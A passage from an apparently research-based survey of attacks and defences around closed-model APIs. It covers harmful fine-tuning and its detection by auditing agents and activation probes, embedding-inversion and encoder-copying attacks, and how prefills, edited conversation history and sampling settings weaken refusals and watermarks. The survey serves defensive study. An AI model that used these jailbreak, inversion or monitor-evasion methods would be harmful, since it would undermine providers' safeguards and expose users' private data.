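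The argument does not apply to a check that considers the whole fine-tuning job. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent that can inspect the dataset and query the original and fine-tuned models before assigning the job a risk score. In more than 1,400 audits, covering eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models, the agent detected 56.2% of malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones.

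The agent's usefulness depends on how rare attackers are. If one job in a thousand is malicious, 100,000 jobs include 100 attacks. The agent would catch about 56 of them and also flag 999 jobs from honest customers, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct. A provider could reasonably use those flags to choose jobs for human review, but not to close accounts automatically.

### Protecting the model during and after training

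A provider can also mix its own safety examples into the customer's data. Training then minimises

L = L_customer + λ · L_safety

where the second term is the loss on examples of the model refusing harmful requests, and λ sets how much they count. This addresses the gap in the ordinary loss, which contains nothing about refusals. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can simply leave the second term out, so the method suits hosted services better. Setting λ too high could make the model refuse harmless requests or learn the customer's task less well.

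Li and colleagues tested defences from before, during and after training against attacks from the other stages. Defences at one stage rarely stopped attacks from another, and how well they worked depended on the model's architecture and whether the model had already received safety training. Mixing in safety data is therefore unlikely to be enough without other checks.

Some developers try to make a model resistant to harmful fine-tuning before anyone fine-tunes it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) tested six such defences on four open-weight models by continuing to train the models on harmful data for three epochs. In all 72 runs with defended models, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The defences often delayed the damage, which may help a provider more than a developer who releases weights, because a provider can limit how long each job runs. The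 limit would have to cover successive jobs on the same model, since Pelrine and colleagues produced their most harmful version of GPT-4 by training it twice.

Tests after training examine the model's behaviour, so they can catch damage from files that looked harmless, but only if the test prompts reveal it. Pelrine and colleagues' most harmful version of GPT-4 gave the worst kind of answer to 3.5% of plain requests and to 80.8% of requests with extra wording. A provider that tested it with only plain requests might have approved it.

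Such tests can also reject honest customers' models. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user reported that a retrained GPT-4.1 mini had failed OpenAI's safety tests, even though an earlier model had passed after training on the same data with the same settings. According to the reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

### Monitoring activations

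Once the customer starts using the model, the provider can monitor each request through the model's activations, which the customer cannot read. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests whether those activations reveal harmful requests that an attacker has encoded to look like something else.

The monitor is a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It takes one layer's activations at the last token of the input and turns a weighted sum of them into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on activations from several fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, some harmless and some malicious. They compared it with OpenAI's moderation filter, with a separate AI model that had not been fine-tuned, and with the fine-tuned model's own judgement of each request.

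| Monitor | Accuracy on encoded harmful requests (lowest to highest of seven tests) | Lowest accuracy on ordinary fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation filter | 0% to 0.2% | 65.9% |
| Separate AI model | 45.8% to 100% | 83.0% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 87.4% to 99.9% | 86.0% |
| Probe on activations | 96.8% to 100% | 99.6% |

The filter missed almost everything because it treated the requests as ordinary text. The fine-tuned model had learned the encoding in training, but a provider cannot safely rely on a model that the attacker has trained. The separate model was trustworthy but sometimes failed to recognise the encoding, even when instructed to look for hidden messages.

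The probe, whose training data included some encoded text, also worked on encodings missing from that data, including one of an unfamiliar type. A probe trained only on plain text did much worse. It was not tested against attackers who adapt to the probe, or against the attacks that Davies and colleagues describe, where the individual requests can be harmless. An adaptive attacker on a hosted service would see only which requests the provider blocked, not the activations or the probe's scores.

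### OpenAI's withdrawal

In 2026 OpenAI began to close its self-serve fine-tuning platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives three dates:

- **7 May 2026:** organisations that had never run fine-tuning could no longer create training jobs.
- **2 July 2026:** organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability as well.
- **6 January 2027:** the remaining active customers will no longer be able to create new jobs.

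The page gives no reasons for the decision, but OpenAI explained it in an email to developers, which *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes. According to the email, newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and prompting is now cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company might be trying to save money.

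Even the remaining customers have few models to choose from. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists only the three sizes of GPT-4.1, and OpenAI scheduled the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. It set the same date for o4-mini, the only model that supported reinforcement fine-tuning.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI models through its Foundry platform, has a different timetable for fine-tuning. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee announced that existing customers could keep fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini until at least the end of September (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Customers would be able to fine-tune GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on Foundry until the base model retired, and use the fine-tuned models for another year. Sawers reported in May 2026 that enterprise customers could still fine-tune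 Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

Access to fine-tuning at OpenAI now depends on the account's history. Two organisations may know the same things about GPT-4.1 and pay for the same API, but only the one that was already using fine-tuned models can still change the weights. Auditors who rely on the public service face the same restriction when they want to fine-tune a model to find out what it can do without its refusals.

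The withdrawal stops new training, but OpenAI will keep serving existing fine-tuned models until it retires the models they were trained from. By late July 2026, it had not announced a retirement date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. A customer who had already trained the refusals out of either model, undetected by OpenAI's tests or monitoring, could keep using the fine-tuned version after January 2027.

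## Embedding endpoints and stored vectors

An embedding endpoint lets a customer do far less than a fine-tuning endpoint does, since it only returns vectors and leaves the model unchanged. Most of the risk comes afterwards, because customers store these vectors, sometimes millions of them, in databases that people without an account at the provider may be able to access.

### What the service returns

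The model behind the endpoint is called an encoder. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large returns 3,072 numbers for a single word and also for a document of 8,192 tokens, the longest it accepts. Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for two vectors of length 1 is

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.96.

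A firm that wants to search its documents by meaning embeds each document once and keeps the results in a vector database, because embedding every document again for each question would be slow and expensive. When somebody asks a question, the software embeds the question and looks up the documents with the closest vectors. Chatbots that answer from a company's files often work this way. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes firms that keep their texts and send only the vectors to an outside company that runs the database. Such systems commonly assume that nobody can turn a vector back into text, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026).

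An attacker might want the texts that the vectors encode, or the encoder, which its developer charges for by the query. Attackers who want the texts differ in what they have besides the vectors. In the notation for oracle games, V is the set of stolen vectors, P is a set of texts paired with their vectors, and Embed is an oracle that runs the encoder on any text.

| Attacker | What the attacker holds | Can query the encoder |
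|---|---|---|
| A^Embed(V) | Vectors | Yes |
| A(V, P) | Vectors and a few matching texts | No |
| A(V) | Vectors alone | No |

These three can be ranked, because anyone who can query the encoder can make as many pairs as they like. But the Embed oracle helps only an attacker who knows which encoder produced the vectors. Morris and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker would know this, because many developers rely on the same few models.

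### Checking guesses against the encoder

An attacker with the Embed oracle can test a guess by embedding it. If the result equals the stolen vector e, the guess is almost certainly the original text. Recovering the text therefore means finding

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

where φ is the encoder. There are far too many possible texts to try them all. Morris and colleagues narrowed the search with a method they named vec2text, which has four steps.

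1. Embed about 5 million short passages with the firm's encoder.
2. Train one model on these pairs to guess a text from its vector.
3. Train a second model to correct a guess, given the stolen vector, the guess's own vector and the difference between them.
4. Guess the stolen text, embed the guess, correct it, and repeat.

In one example, the original sentence gave a German painter's date and place of birth. The first guess had the right name but the wrong date and town, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The third guess lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

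Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from embeddings made by GTR-base, an open encoder, using 50 rounds of correction and several candidates at each round. Keeping only one candidate at each round reduced this to 40.6%. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the best rates were 60.9% for 32-token texts and 8% for texts averaging 81 tokens. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) later obtained 94% for GTR-base and 8.1% for the longer texts with ada-002. They also recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones from ada-002 vectors, although the method was not trained specifically on passwords.

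Morris and colleagues also measured how much the attacker gains by querying the encoder after stealing the vector. A version of the attack that could embed its own guesses recovered 52% of texts exactly, while a version that corrected its guesses without this feedback recovered 4.2%. Both versions were trained on the encoder's vectors. The same distinction appears in the encryption games, where CCA2 attackers keep their oracle after they receive the challenge and CCA1 attackers lose it.

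Vec2text must be trained separately for each encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, which avoids this retraining. An ordinary language model writes a text one token at a time, proposing several continuations at each step. ZSinvert embeds each resulting text and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the stolen vector. It then prompts the language model for sentences similar to the best result and searches again. An optional correction model, trained once on reconstructions from a single encoder, also improved the wording of reconstructions from three other encoders.

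Zhang and colleagues tested ZSinvert on the first 32 tokens of Enron emails, using four open encoders. They asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original, so revealing only the topic would count. GPT-4 classified between 82% and 92% of the reconstructions as leaks, depending on the encoder. The encoder with the 92% rate scored only 21.6 out of 100 for word overlap. Poor reconstructions can still reveal private information, as when a barely grammatical one disclosed that the recipient had won a promotion.

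ZSinvert needs far fewer queries than vec2text, according to Zhang and colleagues, but this advantage shrinks as the attacker inverts more texts. With their settings, one search embeds up to about 28,800 texts (30 × 30 candidates for each of about 32 tokens), and each email took three or four searches. After roughly 50 emails, the attacker would have made as many queries as vec2text needs to collect its 5 million training pairs. ZSinvert therefore suits an attacker who wants a few particular records better than one who wants the whole database.

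### Commercial encoders and short texts

Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text on two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They used 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share of exact matches, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Texts | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
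|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were prompts that people might give a chatbot, selected by keyword, not medical records. Many may follow familiar patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which would make them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how often their models would guess correctly without the vector. Guessing from familiar patterns should work about equally well for all three encoders, so the GTR-base result gives a rough upper limit, and guessing probably accounts for no more than 14.8 of the 47.4 percentage points.

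These rates can vary for the same encoder. An attack in 2023 recovered 92% of texts from GTR-base embeddings, compared with at most 14.8% here. The texts and training data were different, and Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections and followed one candidate at a time. They also trained each model only once. An attacker who searched longer might do better than the table suggests, at least on texts this short.

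Sixty to eighty characters is about a dozen words, while firms often store vectors for whole paragraphs or pages. The vector is the same size either way, so it has less room for each detail of a longer text. Exact matching also becomes harder with length, even if accuracy per token stays the same. If each token had an independent 98% chance of being right, a 32-token text would be entirely correct 52% of the time and an 81-token text 19%. The 47.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker could recover a full page word for word.

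Longer texts are harder to recover exactly, but an attacker can still recover much of their wording. When Morris and colleagues moved from 32 to 81 tokens with ada-002, exact matches fell from 60.9% to 8%, but the word-overlap score fell only from 96 to 84. In 32-token extracts from clinical notes, they recovered 89% of full names, which were invented for the test, although they recovered only 26% of the extracts exactly. They did not test texts longer than 128 tokens. Splitting a long document into passages also gives the attacker several related vectors. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack that uses such vectors as context for one another and produces more coherent text.

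### A few matching texts

The second attacker cannot query the encoder, perhaps because the firm runs a private one, but knows the contents of some of the stored texts. A former employee might have kept copies of a few documents. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) presents an attack designed for this situation.

The attacker starts with an encoder of their own and trains a model on public text to turn its vectors back into words. The remaining task is to convert the firm's vectors into vectors of the attacker's encoder. If vᵢ is the firm's vector for a known text and aᵢ is the attacker's vector for the same text, the attacker looks for the matrix W that minimises

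Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

Suppose each vector has two numbers and the attacker knows two texts. The firm's vectors for them are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker's are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The matrix that fits both pairs rotates every vector by 90 degrees. A stolen vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.8, 0.6), which the attacker's model can turn into text. Real encoders differ in more complicated ways, so the fit is approximate.

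Chen and colleagues scored the results with Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored about 41 on two OpenAI encoders, including text-embedding-3-large. The attacker's model scored only 54 even on vectors from its own encoder, so the conversion lost relatively little. With the same number of pairs, vec2text scored below 20 on the open encoders they tested it on.

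A single pair gave a score of about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors, though their abstract describes one pair as sufficient for a partly successful attack. About 30 pairs were enough for a score above 20. When the attacker's model was trained on a different kind of text from the stored texts, the score for ada-002 fell to 19, even with 1,000 pairs.

### Vectors alone

The third attacker has no matching texts and may not know which encoder the firm used. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that even this attacker can learn something. Its method, vec2vec, relies on different encoders arranging texts in similar ways. Two texts that are close together under one encoder tend to be close under another, even though the two encoders' vectors look unrelated.

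The attacker takes a large set of stolen vectors and makes another large set by running different texts through an encoder they can query. They train a translator between the two sets. Its output should be hard to tell apart from real vectors of the attacker's encoder, translating a vector there and back should return the original, and translation should preserve the vectors' relative positions. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of these requirements, the translator did no better than chance at finding the right match.

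The tests covered 20 combinations of open text encoders on passages from Wikipedia. In 18 of them, more than 90% of translated vectors were closer to the correct vector than to any of 8,191 others. One combination gave 92% correct matches with a million vectors from the unknown encoder, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000, so a thief with a small database would get little from this method. Medical records were harder to match than Wikipedia passages, and fewer than half of their vectors were matched correctly in 12 of the 20 combinations.

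Jha and colleagues then used ZSinvert's search to turn translated vectors into text. For the best encoder pairs, GPT-4o classified up to 80% of 50 Enron emails as leaking information. The researchers had trained the translator on a million vectors of Wikipedia text from each encoder. An attacker who stole only a company's email database would have to train on email vectors, which might not match the attacker's own texts as well.

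### Copying the encoder

An attacker who wants to copy the encoder needs an API account but no stolen vectors. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. They sent about 9 million questions and passages to each API and trained BERT, a freely available model, to return vectors pointing in the same directions.

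The search scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the top ten results put relevant documents first, averaged over a range of subjects that were not in the training data.

| | OpenAI | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the queries | $88 | $68 |
| Cost of training the larger copy | $198 | $198 |
| Search score of the original | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| Search score of the copy | 46.7 | 47.1 |
| Search score when the copy embeds only the questions | 47.4 | 51.9 |

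Each copy cost under $300 and achieved about 89% of the original's search score. The copies work as substitutes for the original but do not contain its weights. The attack on language models' last layers did recover actual weights, but they cannot run on their own.

In the test in the last row, the copy embedded the questions and the original encoder had embedded the documents. A thief with vectors made by Cohere's encoder could therefore use a copy to search them by topic almost as well as a paying customer could, even after Cohere closed the thief's account. Morris and colleagues suggest that a copy could also replace some of vec2text's queries. They had not tested this, and small differences between the copy and the original might spoil the final corrections.

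Prior knowledge seems to make copying easier. With 100,000 training pairs, about a dollar's worth of queries, the Cohere copy scored 67.5 on questions similar to its training data, compared with 71.1 for the original. The OpenAI copy scored 59.4, compared with 71.7. Cohere had published a tokenizer in BERT's format, so Tamber and colleagues suspect that it built its encoder from BERT, the same model they used for the copy. Cohere had also released its vectors for two public text collections, so an attacker could obtain training pairs without querying the API.

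Tamber and colleagues recommend that developers start from a model outsiders cannot guess and reveal fewer details about it. This might make copying harder, but it makes security depend on keeping the design secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle. With the full set of training pairs, the copy of OpenAI's encoder kept the same share of its original's search score as the copy of Cohere's did, although the researchers did not know what OpenAI had built its encoder from.

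### Noise and rounding

A firm that protects its stored vectors usually still wants to search them, so the protection has to keep the distances between vectors roughly the same. Morris and colleagues added random noise of typical size λ to each number in GTR-base vectors. At λ = 0.01, search quality fell by about 2%, while vec2text's reconstruction score fell to 13% of its original value. At λ = 0.1, search stopped working.

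Geometry helps explain this. When noise of size λ = 0.01 is added to each number in a 768-dimensional vector of length 1, the noise has a total length of about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. The noisy vector has a similarity of about 0.96 to the original, which is close enough for search. But vec2text's last corrections depend on differences in similarity between 0.99 and 1, and the noise hides those. At λ = 0.1, the similarity is only about 0.34.

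Seputis and colleagues got a similar effect by rounding each number to 8 bits. On one collection, the reconstruction score fell from 59.1 to 19 out of 100, and search quality did not change. But in both tests, the attacker used models trained on clean vectors. An attacker who knows about the noise or rounding could train on vectors altered in the same way, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this might help.

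ZSinvert did not need to adapt. Its word-overlap scores were about the same at λ = 0.01 as at λ = 0.001, roughly 50 to 60 for all four encoders. It searches for texts close to the stolen vector and does not depend on differences of a hundredth in similarity. ALGEN also lost little at λ = 0.01, with its score on ada-002 falling from 38.2 to 35.6. At λ = 0.05 its score fell to 20.6, but the vectors also became less useful, as the accuracy of a classifier trained on them fell from 74.5% to 49.5%.

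Defenders can also add noise calibrated to give a formal privacy guarantee. Chen and colleagues tested two such methods and concluded that none of the defences they tried was adequate. Their figures are more encouraging than that conclusion, since the ALGEN attack scored between 10.9 and 13.1 on protected ada-002 vectors, about the same as on random vectors. They also report that classifiers worked almost as well at the weakest privacy setting as without protection.

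Noise harms search more than classification. In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) tested noise with a stricter privacy guarantee on search systems. At ε = 1, search quality was at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Search worked as well as Kurilenko's own system only at ε = 32,768, which is so large that the guarantee is meaningless. At that setting, an attacker could still match at least 99.5% of the noisy vectors to the originals.

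### Secret transformations

A firm can also transform its vectors with a secret key before storing them. The simplest version multiplies every vector by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling the vectors to length 1.

A secret rotation is better, because it preserves all the similarities between vectors but changes every number. It hinders an attacker with the Embed oracle, whose vectors no longer match the stolen ones, but does much less against an attacker with matching texts. The toy example for ALGEN was itself a rotation, and two pairs were enough to undo it. On real vectors, Kurilenko recovered the rotation with about half as many pairs as there were numbers in each original vector. The attack then identified the right paragraph 99.8% of the time in a reference collection that overlapped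 with the stolen one. Chen and colleagues found that a secret linear transformation reduced ALGEN's score on ada-002 only from 38.2 to 31.7.

An attacker without pairs may still be able to translate the rotated vectors with vec2vec, which treats a rotated encoder like any other unknown encoder. Kurilenko lists this kind of translation among the attacks to which a single rotation is vulnerable.

Kurilenko's SHARD divides the vectors into groups and rotates each group with a different key, so a matching pair from one group does not reveal another group's key. In one test, hiding the key reduced the word overlap of reconstructions from 0.665 to 0.242. But SHARD leaves part of each vector unrotated to make search faster. When that part was large and the attacker had eight matching pairs, the attacker regained much of the lost accuracy. Kurilenko found no number of pairs below which the records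 were safe and does not present SHARD as a guarantee of privacy.

### Access to the files

If noise and rotations fail against some attackers, the firm has to limit who can read the vectors. Restricting the database's API is not enough. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can read the database's files, perhaps through a misplaced backup or a job at the hosting company, but cannot use its API.

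Researchers put 5,000 vectors into each of three popular systems and deleted 500. ChromaDB's API reported that the deleted records were gone, but all 500 vectors remained in its index file. The version of FAISS they tested had no delete function. Weaviate's files grew after the deletion, which suggests that it kept the vectors too, but the researchers couldn't extract them because of its file format.

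Chakraborttii and colleagues then ran vec2text, without retraining it, on deleted vectors for 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people. They recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places. Reconstructions of real intensive-care notes were very poor, probably because the notes used shorthand that vec2text had not learned. The vectors were still in the files, however, so a better method could expose the notes later.

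Their remedy is to encrypt the vectors and destroy the key when a user asks for deletion. In their tests this reduced recovery to zero, and it should protect against all three attackers, including those with matching texts or future inversion methods. Encryption suits deleted vectors because nobody needs to search them. Searching live vectors requires comparing them, which is much slower when they are encrypted. The firm also has to erase the key completely, because an ordinary deletion in SQLite, a widely used database program, can leave the key readable on the disk.

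## Control over sampling, the start of the reply and the conversation history

A customer who sends a prompt to a closed model may also be able to adjust how the system picks each token, write the opening words of the reply, or send back an altered version of the earlier conversation. These affordances do not change the model's weights. During 2026 Anthropic removed or restricted them on its newer Claude models. The models stayed closed and customers learned nothing new about their internals, so only the affordances changed.

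Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Opus, Sonnet, Haiku, Fable and Mythos are lines of Claude models.

| Date | Model or software | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | A request can set temperature or top_p, but not both |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | The API rejects prefills |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | The API rejects non-default values of temperature, top_p and top_k |
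| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | The same limit on sampling reaches the Sonnet line |
| 20 August 2026 | Python library, version 1.0 | The library no longer includes the three sampling settings |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | The API rejects forced tool choice and, for new accounts, ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it |
| 28 September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | Reasoning works only in the account that produced it, or a linked one |
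| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Both restrictions on reasoning apply to every account |

Sonnet 4.6, which came out twelve days after Opus 4.6, also rejects prefills, according to the *Model Migration Guide*. Anthropic had expanded the feature as recently as January 2025, when it began to allow prefills in requests that use tools.

An attacker profile has to name the model, because older models still accept inputs that newer ones can reject. The Sample oracle described earlier takes a prompt, opening words for the reply and a temperature. Haiku 4.5 accepts all three, but its successor, Haiku 5.5, can reject the last two. Someone who knows nothing about the internals of either model is a black-box attacker in both cases, so that label alone doesn't specify which inputs the attacker controls.

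### What the sampling settings do

The temperature T divides every logit, so the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens with logits zᵢ and zⱼ is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T). This ratio moves towards 1 as T rises.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability, whereas logit bias can. The other two settings, top_k and top_p, remove unlikely tokens altogether. The top_k setting keeps the k most likely tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9 and the temperature is 1, the first two tokens are enough, and the system rescales their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of 2, their probabilities add up to only 0.81, so top_p keeps the third token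 too.

Anthropic has not given a security reason for removing these settings. In its migration guide for Opus 5, Anthropic recommends guiding the model's behaviour through prompting, and adds that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs.

A provider could still have a security reason to restrict the temperature setting. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model makes a single choice about whether to refuse a harmful request, and that it refuses 99% of the time at a temperature of 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds of refusal, so 99 to 1 becomes about 10 to 1, and the chance of a harmful reply rises from 1% to 9%. Over ten attempts, the chance of getting at least one harmful reply rises from about 10% to 62%. An attacker would gain less than this in practice, because real replies involve many choices and high temperatures also make text less coherent.

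### A setting that can weaken the watermark

One safeguard does depend on the sampling settings, according to Anthropic. Its newer models watermark the text they write with a statistical pattern that readers cannot see. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several words would fit equally well, a model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text's word choices match.

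On 3 November 2026, Anthropic announced that Sonnet 4.6 had the watermark, but warned that text might lack it if the request set temperature, top_p or top_k to a non-default value. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now gives the same warning for six models: Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. It gives no such warning for Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, which reject non-default values for these settings.

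Anthropic does not explain the exception, but it may follow from how the watermark works. The watermark depends on the model having several plausible words to choose from, and the sampling settings determine how many remain. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always takes its top-ranked token, so the key has almost no effect on the choice.

Anthropic has not said that it removed the settings to protect the watermark. It says it added the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, whose marking rules took effect in August 2026, four months after Opus 4.7 came out. It could have removed the settings in preparation for those rules.

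This weakens the safeguard only modestly. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, and that short or heavily edited passages may not show it. Unusually, a customer could switch the watermark off by accident while adjusting a setting for an ordinary purpose, such as getting more consistent answers.

### Prefill and forced tool choice

Given a prompt x, a model normally draws the first token of its reply from P(y₁ | x). If the caller writes the first k tokens, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, the model's first choice is the token after them, which it draws from

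P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The request x is the same in both cases. But with a prefill, the model does not generate the first k tokens of the reply, where a refusal would usually begin.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 calls this kind of prefill "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models" and, in the same paragraph, announces its removal "as part of a change to our API". The natural reading is that Anthropic removed it because of misuse, but the company doesn't say so there, and its migration guide lists replacements without giving a reason. Developers can put instructions in the system prompt or use structured outputs, a feature that holds the reply to a format they specify.

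Anthropic has also stopped callers of some newer models from forcing a tool call. A tool is a function, such as a search or a database query, that the developer describes and the model can ask to use. Normally the model decides whether to call a tool or answer in text, but forced tool choice let the caller require a call to any tool or to a specific one. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives no reason for the change and suggests telling the model in the prompt when a tool applies. Forcing a call resembles a prefill, since the caller settles how the reply begins and the model cannot decline in plain text. Anthropic may have removed the option for that reason, or because forced calls fit badly with models that always reason before they act.

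### Why the start of a reply matters for refusals

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (July 2026), Kwon studied why prefills work on small open-weight models. Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused all 100 harmful requests without a prefill but only three with one. For the requests the model complied with after the prefill, the probe's average harm score was still 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

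The prefill could not have lowered that score, because the model processes the prompt first and later text cannot alter the prompt's activations. The measurement rules out the explanation that the model complied because it had failed to recognise the requests as harmful.

Kwon then tried to bring the refusals back by adding the harm signal to the activations at different points in the reply, while leaving the prefill in place.

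| Where Kwon added the signal | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 7% or fewer |
| The whole window | 41% |
| The first half | 42% |
| The second half, at double strength | 6% |
| The first token only | 9% |

The decision therefore seems to happen early, though over more than one token. The window covered only the prefill and the next 18 tokens, so "half" of it is a short stretch of text. The signal also restores only some of the refusals. A random signal of the same size restored about 14%, so some of the effect came from simply disturbing the model. Copying in the model's own internal state from a refusal worked better, restoring 74%.

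A further test suggests that prefills exploit language models' general tendency to continue the text in front of them, rather than disabling a special safety mechanism. Kwon took a model with no safety training and blocked the early part of its reply from drawing on the prefill. Harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while a comparable block elsewhere had no effect.

The same pattern appeared in three other small models, for a total of three model families, and to a lesser degree in larger models. A 14-billion-parameter model went from refusing every harmful request to refusing 15%. None of these models is close to Claude in size, and the detailed experiments used only two of them. Some Claude models may also behave differently because they reason before giving a visible answer.

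If the harm signal survives a prefill, a provider can use it to detect harmful requests. A prefill can't affect a monitor that reads only the prompt. Kwon's probe caught every harmful request in the test set and flagged no ordinary harmless ones. However, it flagged 12% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, and its confidence was much lower for harmful requests with unfamiliar phrasing.

Another option is to repair the refusal while the model is writing, which Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) do in three steps in *J-Anchor*. They tracked the harm and refusal signals through the prefill and found that both weakened, but only the refusal signal fell to the level for harmless requests.

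1. Just before the reply begins, it measures both signals. If neither is high enough, it does nothing.
2. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal, based on those measurements.
3. At each token of the prefill, and later if the signal drops again, it adds back whatever is missing.

The defence substantially reduced the success of short and long prefills on four open-weight models, and largely preserved their reasoning and their answers to harmless requests. It needs no retraining, but it requires modifying the model's activations. A closed provider could run it on every request, but someone who had downloaded the weights could leave it out. Anthropic chose the simpler option of refusing prefills, which also deprives honest customers of the feature.

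### Edited history

Callers can still write text attributed to the model after an API removes prefills. A chat model ordinarily has no memory between requests, so the caller sends the whole conversation each time, including the model's earlier replies. The caller can rewrite those replies or invent new ones. If the invented replies show the model helping with something harmful, it may continue helping.

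In the system card, Anthropic calls this a full-turn prefill, unlike the partial-turn prefill it removed. Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable to full-turn prefills, though less so than other models. Anthropic describes partial-turn prefills as more powerful. After a full-turn prefill, the model still writes its next reply from the first word, so it has a chance to refuse.

An API could prevent this by storing every conversation and accepting only new messages from the user. Anthropic began testing server-side storage in November 2026, but the feature was optional and meant to let developers send smaller requests.

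### Tying reasoning to a conversation and an account

Anthropic now checks for edited history in one situation, which involves the model's reasoning. API customers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks" and send the blocks back with the next request so that the model can build on its earlier work. Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking* describes three restrictions on the blocks.

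| The block works only with | If the caller breaks the restriction |
|---|---|
| The same system prompt, tools and earlier messages | The API rejects the request, or drops the block if the caller has chosen that option |
| Certain models | The API drops the block and the model answers without it |
| The same account, or a linked one | The API drops the block and the model answers without it |

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* article for customers says that editing the conversation before a block could lead Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Companies could then train rival models on the reasoning without permission, which Anthropic calls illicit distillation. According to Anthropic, the account restriction makes it harder for these companies to move collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban. It also protects privacy, because a leaked transcript may contain reasoning that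 its owner cannot read and does not know is sensitive.

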